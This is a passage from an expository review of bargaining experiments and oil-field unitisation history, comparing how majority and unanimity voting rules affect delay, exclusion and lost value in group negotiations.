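The model predicts that a proposer under majority rule will keep £14, give £6 to one partner and leave the third player with nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer will keep £8 and give £6 to each of the others. The model also predicts that every first proposal will pass. The students passed 87 per cent of first proposals under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity, and neither figure rose or fell systematically with practice.

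Proposers also asked for less than the model predicts. Under unanimity, 99 per cent asked for between 31 and 40 per cent of the money, and only one in nine asked for the predicted 38 to 40. Under majority rule, the most common demands were 50 and 60 per cent, and fewer than one proposer in twenty asked for more than 68. About half of the majority-rule proposals in the first game split the money equally among all three players, but in the last ten games 78 per cent left one player with nothing. Those proposals gave the proposer's partner 42 per cent on average, compared with the predicted 30.

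### More votes to win, or tougher voters?

The gap between 87 and 70 per cent could arise even if responders behaved the same way under both rules, so it does not show that a veto makes anyone bargain harder. If each responder independently accepts four offers out of five under either rule, a proposer succeeds 80 per cent of the time when one partner is needed and 64 per cent of the time when two are needed. That difference of 16 points is about as large as the real one.

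Miller and Vanberg tested whether people behave differently under the two rules by comparing how individuals voted on the same offer. A person can accept or refuse an offer of 30 per cent regardless of how many other votes the proposal needs, so arithmetic alone cannot explain more frequent refusals by individuals. At the predicted level of 30 or 31 per cent, responders refused 48 per cent of offers under majority rule and 64 per cent under unanimity. Below that level, they refused 92 per cent under majority rule and 100 per cent under unanimity. The difference remained after Miller and Vanberg controlled for the proposer's share and the number of games the voter had played.

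Above 31 per cent the difference disappeared, and responders accepted about 90 per cent of offers under both rules. The tougher voting appeared only for offers that barely matched what a player could expect from another round. The evidence for it comes from only 149 votes, on offers of exactly 30 or 31 per cent.

Risk may explain why the rule matters at this level. In the model, a player who refuses £6 can expect £6 on average from the next round under either rule, but the outcomes vary more under majority rule. Under unanimity the player has a one-in-three chance of £7.20 and otherwise gets £5.40. Under majority rule the player is equally likely to get £12.60, £5.40 or nothing. A cautious person would therefore be more willing to refuse under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg favour an explanation of this kind, in which the danger of exclusion makes people more timid under majority rule. This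 explanation does not require the veto to make anyone greedy. Some students may also have refused to look tough, as in the bluffing model of Piazolo and Vanberg.

Responders gained little by refusing offers under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg found 22 cases under this rule in which a responder's refusal counted and led to a second round. These responders had turned down 28 per cent of the money on average, and the next offer gave them 32 per cent. But the sum had shrunk from £20 to £18, so their offer rose only from about £5.60 to £5.76.

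### Groups of three and groups of seven

Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to rise with group size, and to rise more steeply under unanimity than under rules that require fewer votes. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, tested both conjectures with 101 Oxford students. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50. A failed round now cost half the remaining money instead of a tenth.

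| Group and rule | First proposals that passed | Proposer's average demand | Demand the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, majority | 88% | 40% | 83% |
| Three, unanimity | 74% | 36% | 66% |
| Seven, majority | 75% | 25% | 76% |
| Seven, unanimity | 67% | 18% | 52% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules, as Buchanan and Tullock expected, but the gap between the rules did not widen. It was 14 points in groups of three and 8 points in groups of seven. The evidence for the gap is limited, because the experiment had only eight sessions and students in the same session influence one another. Once Miller and Vanberg allowed for this, the effect of unanimity in groups of three was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

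Under the unanimity rule, larger groups agreed more often than expected because individual responders refused less often. Responders accepted 84 per cent of proposals in groups of three and 91 per cent in groups of seven. If six responders each accepted independently with a probability of 84 per cent, all six would agree 35 per cent of the time. At 91 per cent, they would all agree 57 per cent of the time. In fact, all six agreed 67 per cent of the time, presumably because several people tend to refuse the same greedy proposal.

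Majority rule, meanwhile, lost some of its advantage. In groups of seven, 45 per cent of majority-rule proposals gave money to exactly four people, including the proposer. If the three players left out vote no, such a proposal passes only if all three of the proposer's partners accept it. About 10 per cent of proposals paid a fifth member, which Miller and Vanberg interpret as insurance against a single refusal. Another 42 per cent gave something to everyone.

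Miettinen and Vanberg's commitment model allows much worse delay than this among seven parties. The Oxford students could not commit to a demand or even announce one, so the experiment does not test that model, but it does show that adding veto players need not by itself stop negotiations.

The second experiment also casts doubt on the finding that people are more likely to reject a given offer under unanimity. In groups of three, responders offered something below a third of the money accepted 54 per cent of the time under majority rule and 57 per cent under unanimity. In groups of seven, responders offered less than a seventh accepted 51 per cent of the time under majority rule and 75 per cent under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg conclude that, for a given type of proposal, neither the rule nor the size of the group made people significantly more likely to refuse.

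Miller and Vanberg still see support for the earlier finding in groups of three. Under majority rule two partners can share everything, so an offer below half can seem low. When they count such offers as low, responders accept 74 per cent of low offers under majority rule and 57 per cent under unanimity. But this comparison no longer holds the offer constant, because an offer of 40 per cent counts as low under majority rule, while under unanimity only offers below a third do. People may well accept the better offers more often.

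The two experiments may differ because delay was costlier in the second. When a failed round destroys half of the money, a player in a group of three can expect only 17 per cent of the original sum by refusing. Proposers under unanimity rarely made offers close to that, so the second experiment had almost none of the offers most likely to tempt a player to hold out, those worth about as much as another round. It provides good evidence that unanimity causes more failures, but little evidence of how people with a veto respond when delay costs them little.

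### Bargaining without a fixed order

In both experiments, a strict procedure determined who could propose and when. Perhaps proposals failed under unanimity because that procedure gave one person an advantage the others resented. In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) instead let three players make and accept offers whenever they liked.

The 105 participants in Vienna saw a triangle of circles on their screens. Each circle stood for one way to divide €30. A player could propose a division by clicking on its circle, or join another player by clicking on the circle they had chosen. Once enough players had stayed on the same circle for five seconds, the deal was final. The money shrank by 10 per cent every ten seconds.

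Groups took an average of 8 seconds to agree under majority rule and 24 seconds under unanimity. Delay cost them money in 25 per cent of games under majority rule and 46 per cent under unanimity, with average losses of 4 and 15 per cent of the original sum, respectively. Practice did not remove the difference, as losses in the last six games were still 3 and 13 per cent. The extra delay under unanimity therefore does not depend on a randomly chosen proposer.

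Under unanimity, 90 per cent of deals divided the money equally among all three players. Under majority rule, half of the deals split it equally between two players, and 14 per cent split it equally among all three.

The few unequal deals under unanimity look like cases of successful holding out. One player got more than a third of the available money in 19 games, and 18 of these deals came after the first ten seconds. In most of the 19, that player had never clicked on a circle that would have given them a third or less. But players who more often clicked on circles favouring themselves earned less on average than those who stayed with the equal split, because their occasional successes did not make up for the money lost in waiting.

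Under majority rule, if two players had clicked on an equal split between them, the third could break up the deal only by offering one of them more than half. Tremewan and Vanberg suggest that this is one reason the person who proposed the final deal often got less than their partner. The three towns could keep outbidding each other in this way indefinitely, but in the laboratory time pressure kept the bidding short.

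Giving one member a veto can slow a group down. Miller and Vanberg describe a 2010 experiment by Kagel, Sung and Winter in which three players bargained under majority rule, but one had a veto. A proposal still needed only two votes, but one of them had to be the veto player's. The veto player got a larger share than the others, both when proposing and when responding, and the groups took longer to agree and lost more money than groups without a veto player. Since the number of required votes was the same, the extra delay must come from having one member whom nobody could replace.

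### What talking does under each rule

The players in these games could communicate only through offers and votes, but real negotiators usually talk first. Two experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, show how much such talk matters. *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014) studied majority rule, and *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) repeated the design with a veto for every player.

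Groups of five divided 250 tokens, worth five dollars, and lost 20 per cent of what remained after each failed proposal. In some sessions, once the computer had chosen a proposer, players could send non-binding chat messages to the whole group or privately to particular members until the proposer submitted a division. The table gives the proposer's share in deals that passed at the first attempt. It covers the last five of 15 games, when the players had some experience.

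| Rule | Chat | First proposals that failed | Proposer's tokens | Tokens the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | No | 13% | 110 | 170 |
| Majority | Yes | 15% | 144 | 170 |
| Unanimity | No | 44% | 64 | 90 |
| Unanimity | Yes | 7% | 50 | 90 |

Under majority rule, responders used conversation to compete for a place in the deal by saying how many tokens they would accept for their vote. By the last five games, 93 per cent of conversations included such an amount, and players sent most of these requests to the proposer in private. In one exchange a responder asked for 50 tokens, the proposer suggested 40, and the responder agreed. Proposers tended to make deals with the two players who asked for the least, and a player left out of one deal was more likely to ask for less in the next game. Players accepted 96 per cent of offers that met the amount they had named.

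Chat brought the proposer's share much closer to the model's prediction. Without it, proposers had to guess what each person would accept and offered extra to be safe. Experience alone did not raise their share, since proposers who played 30 games without chat took no more than those who played 15. According to Agranov and Tergiman, Baranski and Kagel found a similar effect in groups of three dividing 30 dollars. Proposers took 14.60 dollars on average without communication and between 17.60 and 19 with it, compared with a prediction of 20.

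Under unanimity a player gains nothing by offering to accept a smaller share, because the proposer needs every vote anyway. The conversations were almost entirely public, and four out of five contained appeals to fairness or equal shares. Of the proposals that passed at once, 94 per cent gave everyone exactly 50 tokens. Groups kept 99 per cent of the money with chat and 85 per cent without it. Talk has a similar effect between two parties, who always need each other's consent. Agranov and Tergiman cite experiments that Roth described in 1995, in which conversation before an offer reduced disagreement and made shares more equal.

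In the silent groups under unanimity, the share of proposals that failed rose from 6 per cent in the first game to 44 per cent in the last five. Over the same period, the share of proposers who suggested an equal split fell from 44 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Proposers had learned to ask for more, and the rejected proposals would have given them 74 tokens on average. Under the model, responders should have let them keep 90.

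Talk may have prevented this by keeping the equal split in everyone's mind. In the last five games with chat, 12 of the 75 groups exchanged no messages before the first proposal. More than 80 per cent of their proposers still offered an equal split, and more than 90 per cent of these proposals passed. The players had presumably picked up the habit in earlier conversations in the same session.

When players could talk, unanimity caused no more delay than majority rule, and possibly less. The difference between 7 and 15 per cent may be chance, since each treatment had only three sessions, but the large gap found between the silent groups disappeared. Groups that could talk therefore had little reason to give up their vetoes for speed. This result comes from groups of five people with identical positions, who could each see that an equal split was reasonable.

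Miller reports in *Group Size, Decision Rules, and Communication in Legislative Bargaining* that free conversation reduced delay under both rules and made individuals more willing to accept proposals. Agranov and Tergiman found no reduction in delay under majority rule. Their majority-rule groups passed 87 per cent of first proposals even without talking, so there was less delay for conversation to reduce than under unanimity.

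### When talk costs money and the parties differ

Chatting in these experiments took a minute or so and cost the players no money. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), however, every second of talk increased the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. If that happened, each player received a fallback payoff. These payoffs added up to less than the sum the players could divide, so the group lost money whenever talks broke down.

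Unanimity led to longer talks and more breakdowns when the players had unequal fallback payoffs, but had neither effect when the payoffs were equal. Merkel (2018), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, lists the fallback payoffs as 20 for each player; 0, 20 and 40; or 0, 0 and 60. Each set adds up to 60, so a breakdown was equally costly to the group in all three cases, and only the players' relative positions differed.

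An example shows why this could matter so much. Suppose three players can divide 100. If each has a fallback payoff of 20, an equal split gives everyone 33.3, a gain of 13.3, and it is hard to argue for anything else. If the fallback payoffs are 0, 0 and 60, the third player will not accept 33.3. That player might demand 73.3, which would give all three an equal gain over their fallback payoffs. The others could reply that 60 is already generous when they would have only 20 each. Both sides can appeal to fairness, so there is no obvious answer for the players to be reminded of when they talk, as there was for Agranov and Tergiman's players.

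Majority rule can settle this dispute quickly, because the two weaker players can agree on 50 each and exclude the third, as in the model of Miller and colleagues. The quick agreement hurts the third player, who would have had 60 if the talks had failed.

The experiments on talk are therefore consistent with one another. Under unanimity, talk prevents delay when it helps people settle on a division they all regard as fair, but it can cause delay when they have different claims and each second costs money. All the players in Agranov and Tergiman's experiment were in the same position, so their result does not show that free talk would settle a dispute between unequal parties, and many real disputes arise because the parties are unequal.

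### Small stakes, students and small groups

Rejecting a proposal in these experiments cost players very little. In Miller and Vanberg's first experiment, a failed first round reduced the money from £20 to £18, a loss of 67 pence per member. The computer paid out only one game in 15, so the expected cost was about 4 pence each. A student who felt insulted by an offer could therefore show it by rejecting the offer at almost no cost. In the Los Angeles experiments, players were paid for every game, but a failed first proposal cost each only 20 cents on average.

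Larger losses from delay might make people more willing to accept an unequal deal, but they might also make them bargain harder, since a larger share would be worth more effort. Miller and Vanberg note that groups of three passed almost the same proportion of majority-rule proposals whether a failed round destroyed 10 or 50 per cent of the money. Under unanimity, they passed 70 and 74 per cent respectively. This suggests that behaviour does not react strongly to the cost of delay, at least when that cost is only pennies. Even losing half the money had an expected cost of only 22 pence per member, so a government could not use these percentages to predict how often a treaty worth billions would fail.

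In all of these experiments, participants divide money provided by the experimenter, and delay can only reduce the sum, unlike in the game tested by Agranov and colleagues, where waiting can be beneficial. In *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, Merkel and Vanberg had participants earn the money by answering quiz questions. Proposals under unanimity fell between an equal split and a split in proportion to the points each participant had scored, as did most proposals under majority rule. People may therefore be less inclined to leave somebody out when they believe that everyone has earned a share.

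The university students in the experiments bargained only for themselves, so unlike a minister or a company's lawyer, they had no audience that could hold them to a demand. The experiments also mixed the groups after every game, so players could not build a reputation for stubbornness with the same partners. Both features probably made holding out less useful than it would be in a long-running institution.

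The largest groups had seven members. If each of the other 26 members of a group of 27 independently accepted a proposal with a probability of 91 per cent, it would pass unanimously only 9 per cent of the time. With a probability of 98 per cent, it would pass 59 per cent of the time. The Oxford students became more willing to accept as the group grew from three to seven, and their refusals came in clusters. These data don't show how far either pattern would continue in a larger group, where small differences would have a large effect on the result.

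Small groups also make it hard to judge Miettinen and Vanberg's case for requiring all but one vote. With three players, a majority of two is already an all-but-one rule. The faster agreement under majority rule in those groups therefore fits their prediction that one spare vote removes most of the delay, but it fits equally well with delay that rises gradually with each additional vote required. Groups of seven could distinguish these explanations, because an all-but-one rule would require six votes and a bare majority only four, but Miller and Vanberg tested only the four-vote and seven-vote rules in groups of that size.

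## Laboratory experiments on exclusion and lost value

Agranov and colleagues tested bargaining in which a group may do better by turning down a deal, unlike bargaining in which the money can only shrink and every failed proposal wastes some of it. They had 288 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, bargain in groups of three, half under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each student played 12 matches with changing partners and received the winnings from one of them.

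As in the 24-or-48 example, a group could split $24 at once or wait for a larger sum, which was $48 in some sessions and $96 in others. After each failed round, there was a 20 per cent chance that the match would end and the group would get nothing. In each round, group members could chat for at least 20 seconds, and then the proposer either suggested a division or pressed a button to delay.

The model predicts that groups will wait for $48 only under unanimity, but will wait for $96 under both rules.

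In both cases, groups waited more often under unanimity. When the larger sum was $48, 83 per cent of unanimity groups and 52 per cent of majority groups left the first $24 undivided. When it was $96, the figures were 96 and 76 per cent. The table shows how the matches ended.

| Larger sum | Rule | Group split the larger sum | Group split $24 | Group got nothing | Average earnings per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
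| $48 | Majority | 26% | 59% | 15% | $26.50 |
| $48 | Unanimity | 39% | 31% | 30% | $26.13 |
| $96 | Majority | 40% | 38% | 22% | $47.13 |
| $96 | Unanimity | 56% | 9% | 34% | $56.25 |

With $96 on offer, groups earned about a fifth more under unanimity than under majority rule. With $48 on offer, unanimity groups reached the larger sum more often, but twice as many of their matches ended with nothing, and the two effects cancelled out. Agranov and colleagues attribute this partly to bad luck. Unanimity groups took the 20 per cent risk more often, so more of their matches were bound to end early, but they also lost the gamble about 24 per cent of the time. With average luck, the same behaviour would have earned groups about $29 under unanimity and $27 under majority rule, still much closer than the predicted $32 and $24.

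### Who turned down the small sum

With $48 on offer, about half of the proposers chose to delay under either rule, so the difference between the rules came from the votes. Majority groups rejected 7 per cent of proposals to split $24, and unanimity groups rejected 58 per cent. Only one member had voted no in nearly half of these unanimity rejections, and in 74 per cent of those with $96 on offer.

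Stingy offers do not explain these refusals, because unanimity groups often rejected even an equal split of $8 each. When the larger sum was $48, majority groups accepted this split 96 per cent of the time and unanimity groups 57 per cent. When it was $96, the rates were 97 and 35 per cent. In separate sessions where the sum always stayed at $24, nearly every group accepted the equal split under both rules. Members with a veto were refusing to settle early, and they seldom held out once the larger sum was available. Unanimity groups failed to agree on it in 9 per cent of rounds when it was $48 and 3 per cent when it was $96, and neither rate differed significantly from the rate under majority rule.

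Groups under majority rule waited more than predicted when $48 was on offer and less than predicted when $96 was. Agranov and colleagues attribute the first result to the students' habit of sharing with everyone, which made waiting safer than in the model. They attribute the second to caution, which discourages waiting more strongly under majority rule than under unanimity because a later deal may leave a player out. In a separate task, students put only about 60 per cent of a $2 stake into a gamble that, on average, returned more than they put in.

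The chat messages fit this account. Under majority rule, proposers were more likely to delay after the group had talked about equality, while under unanimity such talk made no difference. This is only a correlation, and groups that like to share may also be more patient.

### How often majorities leave someone out

Two members shared all the money in 39 to 57 per cent of the deals that majority groups reached, depending on the sums involved. Unanimity groups never left anyone out and nearly always divided the money equally.

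Proposers may need practice before they exclude anyone. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) had groups of five students in Pittsburgh divide $25 under majority rule. The money shrank by 20 per cent after each failed round. Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts that the proposer will keep $17, give $4 to each of two partners and leave the other two with nothing. Over 15 games, the share of proposals that gave two members a combined $2 or less rose from 11 per cent in the first two games to 73 per cent in the last two.

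Proposers learned to exclude people but still took less than the predicted share. Those who left two members with almost nothing asked for about $10 for themselves. One reason they did not ask for more is that voters often rejected low offers. Voters accepted none of the 66 offers below $4, 69 per cent of those between $4 and $4.99, and 96 per cent of those of $5 or more, which suggests that many regarded an equal share of the $25 as the least they should get.

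Proposers could still have asked for more. Judging by these votes, a proposal of $15 for the proposer and $5 for each partner would have earned the proposer $13.38 on average, but almost nobody made it. Fréchette and colleagues then ran longer sessions of 25 games and added a graduate student who followed a program of increasingly greedy proposals. The student's $15 proposal passed all three times, yet no other player copied it. By the last three games, proposers asked for $12.05 on average. When the student offered partners only $4 or $4.50, they all refused.

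Later experiments found much the same. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, majorities usually pay only as many members as they need, and proposers get more than their partners but less than predicted. Voters also use standards other than an equal share. In an experiment by Fréchette and Vespa that varied the cost of delay, also described in the survey, about 90 per cent of votes fitted the rule of accepting any offer worth at least as much as going to another round.

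The right to amend a proposal also reduced exclusion, without giving any member a veto. In other sessions, Fréchette and colleagues used Baron and Ferejohn's open rule, under which a second member could offer a rival division before the vote. In the last five games under this rule, 4 per cent of proposals left two members with almost nothing, compared with 65 per cent under the closed rule. Another 44 per cent of open-rule proposals left out one member. The open rule also delayed agreement. Over all 15 games, a quarter of the groups using it failed to agree in the first round, compared with 4 per cent under the closed rule.

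### When bargaining power is hard to work out

Proposers may also ask for less because they cannot tell who would accept a small share. Agranov, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), using groups of three under majority rule. The games lasted at most one, two or three rounds, and the money did not shrink between rounds. In the main versions, everyone knew who would propose next, and the model predicts that the first proposer will take at least 95 per cent of the money.

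Working this out is easy with one round and hard with three. Suppose A proposes first, B second and C third, and everyone gets nothing if all three proposals fail. In the last round, C could take everything. A would then get nothing, so in the second round B could win A's vote without offering anything and leave C out. C would therefore get nothing if A's proposal failed, so A can win C's vote in the first round without offering anything.

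Few players reasoned this way. The table shows how the winners divided the money when the first proposal passed. An equal split here means equal shares among the members who received money, whether two or all three.

| Students | Equal splits, one-round game | Equal splits, three-round game |
|---|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | 22% | 52% |
| University of California, Irvine | 13% | 81% |

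Many of these equal splits excluded one member. In the three-round game, 37 per cent of the deals at the California Institute of Technology were equal splits between two members, and only 15 per cent were equal splits among all three. At Irvine, the two kinds were about equally common. Complexity made the winners share more equally but did less to protect the third member.

The players also made mistakes about whom to exclude. In the two-round game at Irvine, almost two-thirds of proposers who chose a single partner picked the one who was stronger according to the model. That player looked weak because they would have received little if the talks failed, but they were due to make the next proposal. Voters in the longer games also became less willing to accept unequal offers, so offering one partner an equal share was close to the best a proposer could do. The model's most lopsided divisions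 seem to require players who can calculate their prospects and trust others to do the same.

### Parties with a good fallback

When a party has a high fallback payoff, the others can more easily see that it will need a larger share to agree. The model by Miller and colleagues predicts that such a party will do well under unanimity and badly under majority rule, where the others can leave it out. They tested this with 240 students in Bilbao, who divided 100 tokens in groups of three. After each failed proposal, there was a one-in-three chance that the talks ended and each player received a known fallback payoff. The three fallback payoffs always added up to 60, so an agreement created a surplus of 40 tokens.

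Under unanimity, players with higher fallback payoffs received larger offers and earned more, as predicted. Under majority rule, the other players included the one with the highest fallback payoff significantly less often, but that player earned significantly less only when the fallback payoffs were 0, 0 and 60.

The veto caused large losses for the group. The last two columns of the table give estimates of how much of the surplus the players lost when talks broke down, assuming that proposals passed at the same rate in every round.

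| Fallback payoffs | First proposals passed, majority | First proposals passed, unanimity | Surplus lost, majority | Surplus lost, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 77% | 46% | 9% | 28% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 78% | 30% | 9% | 44% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 79% | 38% | 8% | 35% |

When the three players would get 0, 0 and 60 tokens if talks broke down, the others offered the third player only 51 on average under unanimity, so many refusals made sense. But some refusals were mistakes, since players who would get nothing from a breakdown lost substantially, on average, when they cast the only no vote. They may have refused out of anger at an unequal division or in the mistaken hope of a better one.

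Majority rule avoided most of these breakdowns because two players could settle without the third. When the two players with no fallback payoff take 50 each, the third loses a fallback payoff of 60, but the group's total rises from 60 to 100. If the third player's fallback payoff were 110, the same deal would reduce the total by 10, and the other two would have just as much reason to accept it. The experiment included no such case, so it measured the value lost through vetoes but not the losses that vetoes could prevent.

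### Dividing a loss

Groups must sometimes divide a burden, such as cuts in emissions or the cost of a waste dump. Kim and Lim (2024), in *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses*, studied this with 271 students in Hong Kong. Each student started a game with 400 tokens, and the group had to divide a loss of 50 tokens per member. The loss grew by 20 per cent whenever a proposal failed.

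In groups of three under majority rule, one member usually bore almost the entire loss. In groups of five, one member bore nearly all of it in 62 per cent of the deals in the last five games, and two members did in another 27 per cent. A member who bore the whole loss in a group of five kept 150 tokens, while the others kept 400 each.

The groups of five needed only three votes, so proposers could have divided the loss between two members. Putting it all on one member gave them a spare vote at no cost. But when a group divides a gain, proposers must pay for each extra vote out of their own share. Nearly 80 per cent of members in these groups of five voted yes, so support well above a bare majority did not show that a deal was fair.

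The model has many stationary equilibria under majority rule, so it does not predict a single division of the loss. In one equilibrium, all members except the proposer bear part of the loss. The students' behaviour was closest to the most unequal equilibrium.

Under unanimity, members shared the loss, although proposers took a smaller share than the others. The veto therefore protected members much more here than in the division of a gain. It caused little delay, with the last five games averaging fewer than 1.5 rounds each.

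The total loss in this experiment was the same however the group divided it, so putting the burden on one member wasted nothing. Kim and Lim point out that real parties may be unable to bear so much. A single country could not make all the cuts in emissions that the world needs, and its costs would rise as it tried. If each of three countries has costs that grow with the square of its cuts, making one country do everything costs three times as much as dividing the work equally. A majority that protects itself by leaving the cuts to one country therefore raises the total cost.

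### When exclusion destroys value

In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, groups under the closed rule accepted 96 per cent of first proposals, so they lost almost nothing overall. The other three members gained whatever the two excluded members missed, because exclusion affects only who gets the money when the sum is fixed and agreement is quick.

When the sum can grow, fear of exclusion can lead a group to settle early and lose money, even if the deal excludes nobody. In the experiment with $96 on offer, 56 per cent of the groups under majority rule that settled for $24 gave something to all three members. Members who took $8 each could have expected as much as $21.33 each if everyone had waited. The number of people left with nothing therefore does not measure the loss. A rule that guaranteed everyone a share of later deals might have prevented some of these early settlements, but the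 experiment did not test one.

Majorities can also waste value by spending too little on projects that benefit everyone. Agranov and colleagues describe experiments by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey in which groups repeatedly chose between investing in a shared project and paying money to individual members. Groups invested more when the rule required more votes. A majority that takes the money for itself ignores what the others would have gained from the project, but a member with a veto can reject a plan that ignores their interests. The problem may be milder than theory suggests, since *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that majority groups in a similar one-time choice spent substantially more on the shared project than predicted.

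The same danger arises when the parties must produce the surplus before they divide it. Suppose three parties can each put in $10, which doubles, and two of them then split the $60 equally. Each party has a two-in-three chance of getting $30 and a one-in-three chance of losing its $10. A party that dislikes risk may keep its money, and the group then loses the $10 that its contribution would have added.

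Merkel and Vanberg's quiz experiment suggests that people may be reluctant to exclude contributors. If contributors can count on this reluctance, majority rule need not discourage them from contributing. Otherwise, they may contribute less, and the group can lose value before anyone makes a proposal. Its voting record will show only quick agreement, not this loss.

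## The record of institutions that used or changed their rule

An experimenter can assign a voting rule at random, but real institutions choose their own, and parties that would lose from a change try to prevent it. A comparison between two institutions therefore reflects whatever led them to choose different rules, as well as the effect of the rules. Still, real institutions have large stakes, negotiations that last for years and parties with very different interests, which the laboratory cannot offer.

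### Oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and Wyoming

Several firms often hold leases above one oil reservoir. In the United States, oil belongs to whoever pumps it out, and it flows underground towards the wells. Each firm therefore drills many wells and pumps fast to get the oil before its neighbours do. This wastes money on wells and lowers the pressure that pushes oil to the surface, so some of the oil stays in the ground for good. Firms can avoid the waste through unitisation, in which one firm operates the whole field and all share the net revenue. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite a trade journal's estimate from the 1940s that some types of field could yield two to five times as much oil if unitised early.

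Libecap and Wiggins compare three states that had different rules between 1948 and 1975. Texas required every firm on a field to consent to forming a unit. Oklahoma could force all the firms on a field into a unit once those with 63 per cent of the acreage agreed. In Wyoming, most oil land belonged to the federal government, which used majority rule. The table shows how much of each state's oil came from units that covered a whole field.

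| Year | Texas | Oklahoma | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 0% | 9% | 58% |
| 1957 | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| 1966 | 18% | 31% | 74% |
| 1975 | 20% | 38% | 82% |

Oklahoma's first compulsory law, in 1945, required 85 per cent approval, and the state lowered this to 63 per cent in 1951. Over the next six years, the unitised share of output rose from 11 to 26 per cent in Oklahoma and from 2 to 5 per cent in Texas. Oklahoma's share then fell to 18 per cent by 1959 before rising again, so the rise after 1951 is only weak evidence that the lower threshold increased unitisation.

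Approval records give more direct evidence that the power to compel mattered. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 134 units lacked unanimous approval, with support ranging from 67 to 99 per cent. Under the Texas rule, none of these units could have covered its whole field unless the other firms had won over every objector.

Libecap and Wiggins also tried to allow for the size of each state's fields and how far firms had depleted them. They estimate that Oklahoma's policies raised its unitised share of output above Texas's by 14 percentage points in 1975 and by an average of 37 points over the whole period. The 1975 estimate is close to the actual gap of 18 points, but the average is hard to believe, because the actual gap averaged only 16 points and Oklahoma's unitised share itself averaged 26 per cent.

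The table also understates cooperation in Texas. When some firms refused to join a unit, the state regulator often let the others form one around them. In 1971 the 15 largest of these partial units produced 26 per cent of the state's oil, and units covering whole fields produced another 14 per cent. The combined share of 40 per cent was larger than the 35 per cent produced by Oklahoma's fieldwide units that year.

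Letting firms go ahead without holdouts prevented deadlock, but the partial units they formed were a poor substitute for full unitisation and left much of the waste in place. A 1957 estimate put recovery at 39 per cent of the oil in a partly unitised field and 44 per cent in a fully unitised one. On the Slaughter field in west Texas, firms formed 28 separate units and spent more than 150 million dollars on 427 wells along the boundaries to stop oil from moving between them.

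### Disputes over what a lease is worth

Firms that form a unit have to agree on permanent shares. Once one operator runs the whole field, nobody can tell which lease a barrel of oil would have come from, so the firms cannot correct a mistake later. They base the shares on estimates of what each lease would have produced. These are easy to dispute, because a well reveals only the rock around it and each firm's engineers interpret the gaps between wells in their own way. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of porosity, the proportion of the rock that can hold oil, differed by 60 to 100 per cent, and the dispute helped to delay agreement for nine years.

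An invented example shows why a small firm may gain by waiting. Suppose a field is worth 150 million dollars if the firms unitise now and 140 million if they wait a year. A firm offered 4 per cent would get 6 million now. If it refuses and wins 5 per cent a year later, it gets 7 million, and any share above 4.3 per cent would make refusal worthwhile. A firm offered half of the field would need almost 54 per cent after a year to come out ahead, so it would have to take nearly four percentage points from the others.

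Libecap and Wiggins likewise expect small firms with very productive leases to be the most likely to refuse. The value of these leases is the most uncertain, so an owner can more easily believe, or pretend, that the formula undervalues them. A firm with many leases on the same field can expect some overvaluations to offset undervaluations, and it loses more from delay. The others cannot easily buy off a small firm, because every firm would then claim to have private evidence of a rich lease. This is the bluffing problem that Piazolo and Vanberg model. The problem shrinks as a field empties and the remaining oil becomes easier to estimate, so Texas firms typically formed units late, when much of the benefit had gone.

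Wyoming's high share owes more to timing than to majority rule. On federal land, firms usually formed a unit within six months of identifying a promising formation, before anyone knew where the oil was. They could agree to divide revenue by acreage because no firm knew whether this would help or hurt it. Buchanan and Tullock imagine someone choosing a constitution under the same kind of uncertainty. When firms on federal land developed a field before trying to form a unit, their talks dragged on and often failed, as in Texas and Oklahoma. Drillers discovered Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, in 1917, but firms did not unitise it until 1939.

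Federal rules also gave firms reasons to join. Leases in a unit lasted as long as the unit did and were exempt from a limit on how much land one firm could lease in a state. A firm that thought the operator was neglecting its lease could drill there itself. If it found enough oil, it could claim a share of the revenue and several times its drilling costs. Only the comparison between Texas and Oklahoma, where firms could form units only on developed fields, comes close to isolating the effect of the voting rule.

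Even that comparison has a serious weakness, because the firms that refused to join units also helped decide the states' laws. Texas had many more small producers than Oklahoma, and its regulators let them drill more wells per acre than large firms. A one-acre lot in Kilgore had 27 wells. Dense drilling let a small firm drain oil from under its neighbours' land, and a unit that divided revenue by acreage would have ended this advantage.

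Some of these firms were therefore protecting a high fallback payoff rather than holding out for a larger share of the surplus. A majority could have made them worse off than before, even if the field as a whole gained. Others may have doubted there was any surplus. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that unitisation can fail to raise the total because the contracts leave too much unsettled.

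Small producers blocked every attempt to pass a compulsory law in Texas from 1949 to 1975. A later proposal, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* (2013), the "Oil and Gas Majority Rights Protection Act", died in committee. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that the influence of small producers only partly explains the difference between the two states, and that patterns of land ownership also contributed. Either way, Texas probably kept the unanimity rule partly because it had more owners who could gain from a veto. Those owners would have made agreement harder under any rule, so the gap between the states probably overstates the rule's effect.

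After Oklahoma forced two large oil fields into units, firms that had lost the vote tried to repeal the law in 1947 and then challenged it in the state supreme court. Both attempts failed. By 1951 one of the two fields, West Cement Medrano, was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it would have without a unit, and the legislature lowered the threshold to 63 per cent with little controversy.

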